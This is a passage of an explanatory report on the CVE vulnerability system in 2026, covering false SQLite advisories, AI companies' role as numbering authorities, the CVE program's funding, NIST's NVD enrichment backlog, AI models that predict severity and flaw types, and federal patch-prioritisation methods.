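MITRE's public form does not properly verify who is submitting a request, according to Berger. No later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Coopersmith describes an "honor system" in which MITRE and most other CNAs that number flaws in other people's software trust requesters to have checked their claims. Many of these CNAs lack access to the software or the money to test each claim.

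Hipp said that MITRE had not contacted SQLite's developers. The rules only recommend that a CNA try to notify the maker, although one forum participant assumed they required it. A CNA of last resort may skip this step when the maker is not a CNA, and SQLite's maker is not one. If SQLite became a CNA, it would get the first chance to assess such claims. Hipp looked at the procedure for joining and decided it was too much work.

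NIST's analysts may have caught some false reports before their work slowed in February 2024, as Berger argues, but their main task is enrichment, and an analyst can score a well-written false report as easily as a true one. The six advisories would have been easiest to stop before they received CVE numbers. Anyone who compared them with SQLite's public source code could have rejected them without running a test, and software could do much of that comparison. This would not work for products whose source code is secret.

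False records waste the time of administrators who look for a patch that does not exist. Berger also worries that AI agents that repair software automatically might change working code in response to an invented flaw.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

An AI company that becomes a CNA does not automatically get the right to number every flaw its models find. OpenAI (2025) is a CNA for its own products and services, and its policy covers problems that outsiders report to it. According to Callahan, Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are in other people's software, and the maker's CNA still has the first right to assign CVE numbers to those.

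In April, CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Johannes Kaspar Clos of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said he would welcome AI companies as CNAs. He would also have preferred them to disclose what their models could do before release.

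### The Frontier AI Researcher CNA pilot

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a trial role for AI companies that find flaws in other organisations' products. The program created it because these companies may find flaws faster, and in more kinds of software, than its existing processes can handle. The pilot is open to "flagship AI organizations" that can show enough real-world use or impact to justify the program's attention. It has no numerical threshold for eligibility, and its document names no participants. The program will review the results after six months and may continue, change or end the pilot.

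Participants must follow the ordinary CNA rules as well as stricter ones. These would have kept out most or all of the invented SQLite flaws:

| Check | Request through MITRE's form | Participant in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Requester's good-faith statement, then whatever checks are practical | Reproducible evidence and validation by a person |
| Contact with the maker | Left to the finder | Required before public disclosure |
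| Identifying the product | Requester names what is affected | Link to a repository or download, with affected versions |
| Relevance | MITRE gives priority to flaws of public interest | No number if the attack needs an unsupported or unrealistic setup |

However, the SQLite advisories came from an unknown person, and the pilot does not change MITRE's public form. Large AI companies already have staff or contractors who check findings, so the stricter rules apply to the submitters who least need them. The rules may still help if the companies would otherwise send their growing number of reports through the public form.

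#### Coordination with other CNAs

A participant must not assign a number if the product's maker is a CNA. If a project's security policy names another CNA, the participant must work with that CNA unless its terms make this impossible. Otherwise, the participant must tell the maker that they can choose a CNA. If no CNA has assigned and published a number after 72 hours, the participant can do so itself.

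Volunteers who have a few hours a week for security reports can easily miss the three-day deadline and lose the chance to choose a CNA before they have read the report. The deadline presumably does not end an embargo, because participants must also follow a coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws, and under the general rules a CVE record cannot be the first public notice of a flaw.

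#### Volume and usefulness

The pilot sets no limit on how many CVE numbers a participant can issue. It asks participants to help remove duplicates, to pace their disclosures, and to propose a fix where feasible unless the maintainers do not want one. Requiring human validation will probably limit volume more than the promise to pace disclosures, because human review is already the slowest step at Anthropic.

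The rule on unrealistic setups should reduce the far-fetched findings that Stenberg complained about at curl. The program also suggests questions for participants to ask their models, such as whether anyone is likely to run the product in a way that exposes the flaw. It recommends looking first at critical or widely used software, makers that do not respond, and products without a CNA of their own. This would direct the search to software whose users currently get the least help, but also to makers with the least capacity to write fixes.

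#### The board's concerns

The CVE Board discussed the pilot on 19 August, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Members talked about how the wider community saw the pilot's purpose and wording, and reaffirmed that it operates within the existing rules and scopes. They also raised scope, duplicate findings, disclosure and credit as broader problems of AI-assisted discovery. The board agreed to form a small group to recommend adjustments or confirm that none were needed. The minutes don't record who held which view.

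Scope matters because a company with a capable model can find flaws in almost any product, including those that other CNAs cover. Overlap was already a problem before the pilot. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for September 2025, CNAs were testing a "claiming dibs" system in a private GitHub repository, where they could signal that they intended to number a flaw. The August 2026 rules recommend that CNAs coordinate before numbering a public flaw and ask whether the requester has already applied elsewhere.

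Duplicates are likely when several people run similar models on the same code, as the Linux kernel's maintainers have found. Counting is difficult even within one company's findings. Under the CVE rules, flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers, and products that share the same faulty code should share one. Four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two public CVE numbers each. One combines two separate faults in the FreeBSD operating system, which would justify both numbers, but the reason is less obvious for the others.

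Researchers use CVE records as evidence of their work, so credit affects their careers. If a company publishes first, an independent finder who reported the same flaw privately may get no recognition. The rules allow a separate credit field in the record but include no method for dividing credit between simultaneous finders, or between a person and a model.

### Dependence on one funder

The US government has been the CVE Program's only funder since it began in 1999, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run the program nearly expired. Board members received a memo about a possible break in MITRE's support, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). CISA stepped in at the last minute, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) recounts. ITPro's *Security experts claim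 the CVE Program isn't up to scratch anymore* gave March 2026 as the contract's next expiry date.

The program continued past that date, but the public knows little about the arrangement that replaced the old contract. At the April 2026 conference where she called for more AI companies in the program, Cerkovnik said that contracts and funding were "secure" and that funding had "never been an issue", but she declined to give specifics. Her statement could fit the events of 2025 if the money was available and only the contract was late, though a lapse would still have interrupted the service. Two days later, Help Net Security still described the program's position as uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology has asked CISA to consider publishing basic facts such as the annual budget.

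CISA now presents data quality as its main aim. According to Mascellino, its framework of 22 September 2026 covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include how often CNAs correct records after publication, which would count cases like SQLite's. But CISA has set no targets or deadlines, so outsiders cannot yet use the framework to hold anyone to account. The framework also does not appear to measure how long requesters wait for a CVE number.

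As of August 2026, a proposal in Congress would give the CVE program a formal basis in law. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reported that this could strengthen the program's foundation, but that officials warned against overly rigid rules. A law could make it harder for an agency to let the program lapse by accident, although Congress would still have to fund it. Detailed rules in the law could be a problem if they were slow to change, since the program has already had to revise its own rules and start a pilot in 2026.

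### US leadership or shared governance

CISA argues that the US government should stay in charge of the CVE program. Andersen, who heads CISA's cybersecurity division, writes in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that private owners would face conflicts of interest and that splitting up the system would put lives and infrastructure at risk. He calls the agency a neutral steward and points out that its KEV catalog depends on CVE numbers. CISA has also promised to keep the data free. The agency is defending its own role, but continuity is an advantage because tools around the world already rely on the current system and a new body would need time to earn the same trust.

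The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that fragmentation would be harmful but thinks dependence on one government is a likely cause. It proposes a Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would take over the existing records and numbers. Governments, charities and industry would pay for it, and countries other than the US would have a say in running it. National or regional programmes would provide other services on top of the shared list. Beard (2025) reports in *Former ONCD official Leiserson urges White House to foster support* that Nick Leiserson of the institute has argued the proposal would also suit the Trump administration's wish to spend less on security relative to allies.

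During the April 2025 crisis, a group of CVE board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that also wants to end the CVE program's reliance on a single government. Its founders favour moving the program into an independent foundation.

Europe has its own vulnerability databases, but they do not yet remove the need for a common list. The EU's database builds on CVE numbers, and the GCVE entry for Copy Fail reuses the CVE number with a different prefix. If the CVE Program stopped, these databases could preserve and share existing records, but their users would still need to agree on who assigns numbers to new flaws.

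Money from more countries would make a sudden lapse less likely, but it would also slow decisions. Money from industry is harder to assess. AI companies could afford to contribute, but the program has to judge their findings, so Andersen's warning about conflicts of interest would apply directly to them.

Neither side has explained who would pay to test the claims that reach the CNA of last resort. The institute wants the new catalog to reject records with badly formatted fields. This would catch some careless submissions, including the two of the six SQLite records Berger examined that had "n/a" in place of product details. A record of a fabricated flaw would still pass if its fields were filled in correctly, unless a person or program checked it against the software.

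## Analysing CVE records: the backlog at NIST

NIST's analysts enrich the CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with severity scores, flaw types and product names. They generally kept up with new records until early 2024. A backlog then built up, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record.

### How the queue began

The most detailed account of the backlog's causes is a May 2026 evaluation by the Office of Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. It covers October 2023 to December 2025 and draws on interviews, contracts, NVD data and a visit to the analysts.

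NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment. A larger company bought that contractor in January 2021, which made it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement before February 2024. They signed the new contract in May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. The new team did not finish its training until November.

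Money ran short at the same time. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, and nothing in 2024. According to the Inspector General, the division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders transferred extra funds only after enrichment had been stopped for over a month. NIST's lawyers dispute this, saying that the division had asked for more resources and had received one-off sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, while NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million. Their reply doesn't include dates for the requests, so it does not show whether the division asked before enrichment stopped.

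The lawyers also objected that the evaluation ignored the spread of AI and the rapid growth in discovered flaws at the time of the lapse. That growth made the queue harder to clear, but the missing contract, not the growth, explains why enrichment almost stopped in a single month.

### How much NIST can process

At the start of June 2024, about 13,000 records were awaiting enrichment, and NIST had publicly promised to clear them by the end of September. The Inspector General calculated that meeting this deadline would require processing about 6,200 records a month. Clearing the 13,000 records over four months takes 3,250 a month, which leaves about 2,950 for new arrivals. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 records in a month. The Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed about 5,300.

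At that rate, with the same arrivals, the queue would have shrunk by about 2,350 records a month and disappeared around mid-November. Even a full team would therefore have missed the September target, but only by about six weeks. Instead the queue grew to more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025. NIST had cut the expected time per record in May 2025, but it still gave analysts other tasks, such as answering emails from the public.

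NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. CNAs still published more records than that in 2025, and the gap has since grown much wider.

| Measure | Records a month |
|---|---|
| Needed to clear the queue, June to September 2024 | 6,200 |
| Estimated capacity of a full, trained team | 5,300 |
| Most that NIST had processed in any month by the end of 2025 | No more than 5,000 |
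| Average enriched in 2025 | 3,500 |
| Average published in 2025 | 3,980 |
| Published in November 2026 | 17,223 |

In November, NIST received nearly five times as many CVE records as it enriched in an average month of 2025, and more than three times as many as a full team could have handled. If NIST had kept trying to enrich every record at its 2025 pace, the queue would have grown by about 70,000 between 1 January and 5 December 2026, to roughly 97,000.

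Faster work on the easier steps would not close this gap. The Inspector General estimated that severity scores and product names take 80 per cent of enrichment time, and that product names alone take more than half of the total, so severity scoring takes less than 30 per cent. Dropping severity scoring would raise output by at most 43 per cent, from 3,500 records a month to 5,000. If analysts also stopped writing product names, the remaining work would take a fifth of the time and output could reach 17,500 records a month, only slightly more than the number that arrived in November.

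Writing product names is slow because analysts have to state exactly which versions and configurations are affected, in a format that scanners can read. When a product is missing from NIST's dictionary of names, an analyst has to add it. Vendors can propose entries only by email, and even large companies have struggled with the format, so analysts often redo their entries. CISA used to write product names too, but stopped in December 2024, partly because of the time it took. NIST is now the only government source of these names.

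AI may also be adding to this part of the work. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that the number of product names was growing, largely because of discovery tools based on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A flaw in a little-known program can take an analyst longer than one in Windows if the program has no dictionary entry yet.

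### Late analysis of flaws that attackers were using

The Inspector General examined 226 flaws that NIST had not yet analysed when CISA added them to the KEV catalog between February 2024 and December 2025. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34 per cent of them, or about 77.

NIST said in April 2026 that its backlog contained no KEV entries because it had "always prioritized those for enrichment". Both statements can be true, since NIST may have put each of these records first, taken several days over some of them, and finished them all by April. The Inspector General accepts that NIST had a procedure for choosing urgent records, but criticises it for setting no deadline.

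The Inspector General chose the one-weekday standard with the two-week federal deadline in mind. The evaluation does not give the length of the delays, and an agency with two weeks can cope with a two-day delay much more easily than a ten-day one. Copy Fail would have met the standard, since NIST first analysed it on the day CISA listed it.

### Whether NIST's severity scores are worth the effort

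NIST traditionally gave every flaw its own severity score, even when the CNA had supplied one. To test how consistent such scores are, the Inspector General had three of its own cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of 72 flaws, with two assigned to each flaw. They completed 69, and the two gave identical answers for only 8 of those, or 12 per cent. A test with an AI model showed similar inconsistency.

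The test was strict because the specialists' answers counted as identical only if they matched on all eight components that determine a CVSS version 3.1 score, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to click on something. If two people agree on each component 77 per cent of the time, and agreement on one component is independent of agreement on the others, they will agree on all eight only about 12 per cent of the time. Different answers can lead to the same overall rating, so the two specialists may have agreed on "high" or "critical" far more often.

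NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. The Inspector General did not test those analysts, so the 12 per cent figure does not measure NIST's own consistency. Other evidence suggests that people find scoring difficult. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, cite an experiment in which 68 per cent of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws again.

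The Inspector General concluded that NIST should score fewer flaws, which would free about $800,000 over two years. Nearly 80 per cent of CNAs already included scores by August 2025, and CISA was adding scores to records that lacked them. NIST had decided in June 2025 to score only the records that still had no score, but it never made this a formal policy, and its analysts were still duplicating other organisations' scores in December. NIST officials warned that CNAs might give biased scores, but provided no evidence.

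NIST and the Inspector General also disagree about whether the law requires NIST to calculate scores. NIST's lawyers pointed to a statute that requires the agency to assign severity ratings to flaws in open-source software. The Inspector General answered that the statute does not mention CVSS or require a new calculation. In its technical comments, NIST conceded that the mandate may not require a duplicate score for every flaw.

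The test is a good reason not to score every flaw twice. It does not show that a vendor's score is as good as NIST's, because nobody compared both scores against an independent standard.

### Two agencies doing the same work

CISA launched its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, while the NVD was barely functioning. It adds severity scores, flaw types and references, as NIST does. It also uses a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization to help organisations decide how urgently to act. CISA invited NIST to collaborate and issue a joint statement, but NIST did neither.

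Until March 2025, NIST would not use CISA's data to shorten its queue because its system could not show where data came from, so CISA's work would have looked like NIST's. Both agencies were paying the same contractor. The Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases up to December 2025 in which both agencies had completed the same step for the same flaw, and estimated that the duplication wasted about $200,000. NIST's lawyers replied that CISA was duplicating NIST's work, since NIST's mandate came first.

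Both savings are small compared with the shortfall. The $800,000 comes to $400,000 a year, about 5 per cent of the NVD's 2023 funding, and the $200,000 was spread over 20 months. Better coordination would mainly help by letting NIST's analysts spend more time on product names, which CISA no longer provides.

The Inspector General also criticised NIST's communication. Two figures on the NVD's public dashboard were wrong from at least March to July 2025, so outsiders could not tell how long the queue was. In a survey of people who had signed an open letter about the NVD in April 2024, 75 per cent of respondents said they now relied on it less, but 80 per cent agreed that it still offered unique data. The 80 per cent figure is more striking because people who sign a complaint are likely to be more critical than the average user.

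NIST accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations but rejected much of the criticism behind them. Among other things, it agreed to write a strategic plan, set a target date for clearing the backlog and coordinate with CISA.

### The April 2026 rules

NIST received the draft evaluation on 2 April 2026 and announced new rules on 15 April. Booth told the conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Analysts now give priority to three groups of records, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists:

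- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems and systems that control who can log in.

Other rules changed as well:

| Subject | Earlier practice | Since 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New records outside the three groups | Analysts aimed to enrich them all | Listed in the NVD without scheduled enrichment |
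| Severity scores | NIST's own score, with some gap-filling from June 2025 | No routine second score if the CNA has given one |
| Records that change after enrichment | Policy was to analyse them again | New analysis only if the change materially affects NIST's data |
| Unenriched records from before March 2026 | In the queue | Moved to "Not Scheduled" |

"Not Scheduled" means that NIST has no plan to enrich the record soon. Help Net Security quoted that label from the announcement on 16 April, but a version NIST updated the next day uses "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will consider the request if it has the resources.

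The second group could be very large, because the federal government uses a great deal of software. NIST has not published an exact list of the products in this group, an omission that Jericho (2026) complains about in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*. Without the list, outsiders cannot easily check whether NIST is following its own rules. Being in a priority group does not guarantee quick analysis. For example, NIST took nine days to analyse Copy Fail, an operating-system flaw that belonged in the third group from the start.

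A more basic limitation of the KEV rule is that a flaw outside the other two groups gets priority only after someone has used it in an attack.

### What happened to the reported backlog

The Inspector General defines the NVD backlog as records that are awaiting or undergoing analysis. By that definition, NIST could remove more than 27,000 records from the backlog by relabelling them, without analysing any. Jericho compared copies of the NVD dashboard from 14 and 17 April and found that the large "Awaiting Analysis" figure had disappeared, replaced by a new "Awaiting Enrichment" category with very few records.

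The "Not Scheduled" figure then changed in a way that is easy to misread. Jericho noted it down by hand over the following weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Change in "Not Scheduled" |
|---|---|
| 15 April | 123,755 records |
| By 16 April | Down 19,969 |
| 22 to 23 April | Down 18,835 |
| 28 to 29 April | Down 19,906 |
| 7 May | Down again, to 46,788 records |

Jericho asked where the missing 76,967 records had gone and whether anyone was enriching them. NIST had probably moved them to "Modified After Enrichment", a category Jericho's analysis left out. It holds records that have changed since an analyst worked on them. NIST had announced that it planned to move the many older records it marked "deferred" in 2025 to this category in batches. Four drops of just under 20,000 records each look like those batches, although the last came about a week later than planned.

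If so, most of the original 123,755 records had already been enriched once, and the steep fall afterwards did not mean that analysts were catching up. The latest available count, from 7 May, was 46,788 remaining records, about 13 per cent of the roughly 350,000 CVE records that existed by then. Some of them may have been deferred records that NIST had not yet moved.

The share is probably far higher for new records. If NIST still enriches 3,500 records a month, it did not analyse about 80 per cent of November's. At 5,300 a month, the figure would have been 69 per cent. These estimates are based on past capacity, and NIST's new AI tools may have raised its output since.

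Records that NIST has not analysed may still have a score and a flaw type from the CNA or CISA. However, Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, calls the cutback "problematic" because security teams have come to rely on NIST's assessments. The post appeared on the website of a company that sells a replacement for the missing data.

### Predicting severity and flaw type automatically

A program could take over part of the analysts' work if it could read a record and fill in the missing fields. Researchers have mostly tested this on the severity and flaw type fields.

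Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small language model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 records from 2024. Separating the years matters because many descriptions are near-copies of each other, and a random split would have put almost the same text in both the training and test sets. Training took two and a half hours on one Apple chip. Using only the description, the model gave the same severity rating as the NVD for 69.9 per cent of records and the same flaw type for 70.9 per cent. All eight components of the severity score matched for 48.8 per cent.

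A much simpler method based on word counts came within five percentage points of the language model on each measure. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from recognising standard phrases such as "SQL injection". The model was right on only 7 per cent of the 3,023 records with less common flaw types.

The model also tended to rate flaws too highly. It labelled 7,568 records critical, while the NVD labelled 4,800. Only 48.7 per cent of its critical ratings agreed with the NVD, and it missed 23 per cent of the flaws that the NVD rated critical. A team that used these ratings to decide what to fix first would direct more than half of its emergency effort to flaws that the NVD rated lower.

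The model matched all eight components about four times as often as the Inspector General's specialists matched each other. The comparison favours the model, because it had learned from thousands of the NVD's own scores and the specialists had not. Still, the result suggests that the NVD's scores follow regular patterns, which gives some support to NIST's claim that its analysts use a consistent method.

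Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5, on more than 31,000 records. They withheld the CVE number so that a model could not recall the published score. GPT-5 performed best overall. It was right in 89 per cent of cases about whether an attack requires a user to do something, compared with 63 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. It was right in 72 per cent of cases about the access an attacker needs beforehand, against 50 per cent for guessing, and in 85 per cent about the difficulty of the attack, against 84 per cent for guessing.

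The models often failed on the same records, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, which often leave out facts needed for a score. All six models are now out of date, but a better model given only the description would still lack those facts. It would also need the vendor's notice or the code.

#### Checking flaw types against the code

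In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that also reads the advisory, the patch and the flawed code. It chose the right flaw type for 85 of 100 hand-labelled records, or 92 if defensible alternatives count as correct.

They then used the agent to check the flaw types of 15,556 open-source records in the NVD from 2017 to 2026. The NVD's label exactly matched the evidence in the code for 49.7 per cent of records. Another 31.4 per cent had a different but defensible label, often because some flaw types overlap. For 564 records (3.6 per cent), the agent judged that the label contradicted the evidence. People reviewed all 564 and confirmed 434 as errors, so almost a quarter of the agent's flags were wrong.

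These results make the accuracy figures of other studies harder to interpret. The 70.9 per cent accuracy that Dixit and colleagues report for flaw type measures agreement with the NVD's labels, which are often imprecise. Some of the labels counted as errors may be better than the NVD's.

Enrichment sometimes makes a record worse. In one case, the original record correctly described a flaw that let a program read past the end of its memory area. Three days later, enrichment added a second, unrelated flaw type, which was still there in 2026. Another record had the wrong type from the start, and no analyst corrected it because NIST had marked the record as unscheduled.

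### A person against an AI agent

Nong and colleagues also estimated how quickly their agent could reduce a backlog. Three people with security knowledge timed themselves choosing flaw types from the same evidence as the agent. Their median time was 251 seconds per record, while the agent took 61.7 seconds.

The simulation starts with a queue of 27,000 records and updates it once a month:

Queue this month = queue last month + new records − records processed

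One person working 160 hours a month can analyse about 2,300 records, and one agent working the same hours can analyse about 9,300. With 3,500 new records arriving each month, the person's queue grows by about 1,200 a month, while the agent clears its queue in the fifth month.

The figure of 3,500 matches NIST's monthly output in 2025, not the number of new records. With the arrivals of November 2026, the result changes:

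| New records a month | One person | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | Queue grows by 1,200 a month | Queue shrinks by 5,800 a month |
| 17,223 | Queue grows by 14,900 a month | Queue grows by 7,900 a month |

This is easy to fix, because an agent does not need to stop after 160 hours. One agent running day and night could label about 42,000 records a month. Eight people could also keep up with November's new records if they did nothing else.

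The simulation covers only the flaw type, which is a more serious limitation. The Inspector General estimated that flaw types and references together take about a fifth of enrichment time, so even if an agent did both instantly and perfectly, analysts could process only 25 per cent more records. Neither Nong and colleagues nor Dixit and colleagues tried to predict product names, which take the most time.

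The simulation also leaves out the time people would need to check the agent's answers, though Nong and colleagues say that NIST would still need human oversight. At 85 per cent accuracy, the agent would miss the best label for about 2,600 of November's records. If a reviewer needed one minute per record, checking all of November's records would take 287 hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly two people. The agent also depends on public code and patches, so it would probably do worse on commercial software whose source code is secret.

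NIST is building its own AI tools to help with enrichment. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes one called V-etalon, which the agency plans to release on GitHub. The *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a talk on 17 September about an enrichment system based on AI agents, including early results from its use at the NVD. The most useful results would be the time saved on product names and the share of entries that analysts had to correct.

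### Proposals for a different NVD

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, with comments due by 13 October. The request contains 30 questions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST wrote that periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repairs are becoming inadequate, and that it wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system. It also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). NIST had already begun to revise the product-naming standard and held a workshop on it in June.

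One response came from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws. They call for structural changes to the whole CVE system that go well beyond hiring analysts or buying software for the NVD. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) urged respondents to cover vulnerability disclosure programmes, through which finders report flaws.

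The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had made more specific proposals after the Inspector General's report. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* recommends a formal agreement under which CISA would handle urgent flaws and NIST would supply the product names for them. Software would check for duplicates and missing fields before an analyst opened a record. Vendors would submit product names through a website instead of by email. NIST would also set up an advisory council and regularly publish figures on its backlog and processing times.

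The total number of flaws reported during 2026 was forecast to be 60,000. ITIF misreads this figure as the Inspector General's forecast of the backlog at the end of that year.

The website for product names is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because the companies that know their products best would take over part of the slowest step. NIST was already developing one when the Inspector General visited. The website would help less with small open-source projects, whose maintainers often have no time to learn another format, or with flaws that a CNA assigns a CVE number without the maker's help.

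Some of the disagreement is about whether one agency should do this work. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* describes the NVD as a public good that the US invests too little in. The NVD received about $7.6 million in funding in 2023. If costs rose in line with output, enriching records at the November 2026 rate would cost very roughly $37 million a year. The federal government could afford that, but NIST would need time to hire and train the analysts. The last new team took six months to train.

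GCVE (2026) sees the April rules as a sign that central enrichment has reached its limits. It proposes that many organisations add data to shared records automatically. This would spread the work, but users would have to choose between conflicting entries. In the records that Nong and colleagues checked, the quality of flaw types varied more with the organisation that assigned the CVE number (the CNA) than with the year, programming language or severity. Among the 15 CNAs with the most records in the study, the share of exact matches ranged from 39 per cent for Red Hat to 84 per cent for Wordfence.

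## Choosing what to patch when records are incomplete

A large organisation may have thousands of known, unpatched vulnerabilities on its machines and only enough staff to fix some of them. Its administrators need to know which vulnerabilities they have and which to fix first. Since April 2026, NIST has enriched only some CVE records, so administrators often have to do both with less information.

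### How a scanner matches a record to a machine

A scanner that relies on CPE product names works in four steps:

1. It lists the software on each machine, with version numbers.
2. It turns each item into a standard name made up of the vendor, the product and the version.
3. It searches for CVE records that name the same vendor and product, with a range of affected versions that includes the installed one.
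4. It reports each match as an open flaw, usually with a severity score for sorting.

If a record has no product names, the third step has nothing to compare, so the flaw never appears in the results. The administrator may get no warning, because a vulnerable machine looks the same as a patched one. A missing severity score is less serious, since the flaw still appears, though perhaps at the bottom of the list.

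A record with product names can also miss some machines, because many products contain other companies' software and a scanner may recognise only the outer product. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, acknowledges this problem in the KEV catalog, which names the original vendor. Users of a product that contains the flawed software have to ask that product's maker for a fix.

Bos counted 13,441 new CVE records between 15 April and 15 June 2026, leaving out rejected ones. NIST had not scheduled 5,099 of them for enrichment and had not yet added product names to another 1,587 that it had prioritised. Together these are about half of the total. Scanners probably miss a much smaller share, because some CNAs supply product names themselves and many scanner makers also use vendors' advisories or write their own checks. The flaws most likely to go unnoticed are in less common products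 that neither NIST nor a scanner maker has covered.

Only about 20 per cent of the new records had a severity score from NIST. Most organisations can use the CNA's score instead, but Bos points out that FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, tells providers to use NIST's.

### Four ways to rank flaws

| Method | Inputs | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
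| CVSS | Characteristics of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account | Severity from 0 to 10 | High scores for flaws that attackers never use |
| KEV catalog | A CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy | Listed or not listed | Lists a flaw only after the first attacks |
| EPSS | Hundreds of variables, including public exploits and signs of attacks | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Low scores for flaws with little history |
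| SSVC | Exploitation so far, ease of automation, technical impact and importance of the system | A recommended action | Missing answers, especially for older flaws |

Two measures help compare methods for choosing what to patch. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit. Recall is the share of exploited flaws that the method flags.

**CVSS** rates how severe an attack could be, not how likely it is. Akhoundali and colleagues cite research in which its exploitability score had a precision of at most about 0.19, so more than 80 per cent of the flagged flaws were false alarms. Low scores can also mislead. CISA warns that attackers combine flaws rated medium or low with others to take over a system step by step.

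**The KEV catalog** has high precision, because CISA requires evidence of an attack for every entry, but low recall. In February 2026 it was about a third the size of VulnCheck's list, which had 4,599 entries, including CISA's. CISA deliberately leaves out flaws that have no clear remedy or whose reports it does not fully trust, which explains some of the gap. CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning of an attack, but Akhoundali and colleagues found only one entry added on a Sunday and note that attacks discovered at a weekend can take two or three days to appear.

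**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, comes from FIRST, the forum of incident response teams. A machine-learning model recalculates the scores every day, but users cannot see why a flaw got its score. The model may also favour flaws that attackers exploit over a network, because those attacks are easier to detect. It gave Copy Fail a near-zero score eight days before CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

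The latest version of EPSS includes a modified form of a measure from Akhoundali and colleagues. They count the GitHub users who have created, starred or copied a repository with an exploit for a given flaw. With a threshold of 12 users, their measure had an F1 score of about 0.51 against the KEV catalog. F1 combines precision and recall, so a measure with 51 per cent on both would get this score. The test covered only flaws with an exploit on GitHub, which are about 2.5 per cent of all CVEs.

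Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) turns the answers to a series of questions into an action instead of a score. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) lists the actions as "track", "attend" and "act". An administrator can see which answer led to the decision, but someone has to supply the answers.

According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency publishes its part of the answers for every CVE number. But Garrity puts the coverage at 45.8 per cent in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own answers, but figures from Akhoundali and colleagues give a similar share, about 42 per cent, for February 2026. CISA started this work in 2024, so most of the gap is probably in older records.

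### Federal patching deadlines

BOD 26-04 is CISA's current order on patching for US federal civilian agencies. CISA issued it on 10 June 2026 to replace two earlier directives, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*. BOD 19-02, from April 2019, covered critical and high-severity flaws on internet-accessible systems. BOD 22-01, from November 2021, created the KEV catalog and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021.

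The new directive sets deadlines with a simplified version of SSVC. It has four questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine exposed, meaning that untrusted people can reach it over a public network?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would a successful attack give total or only partial control?

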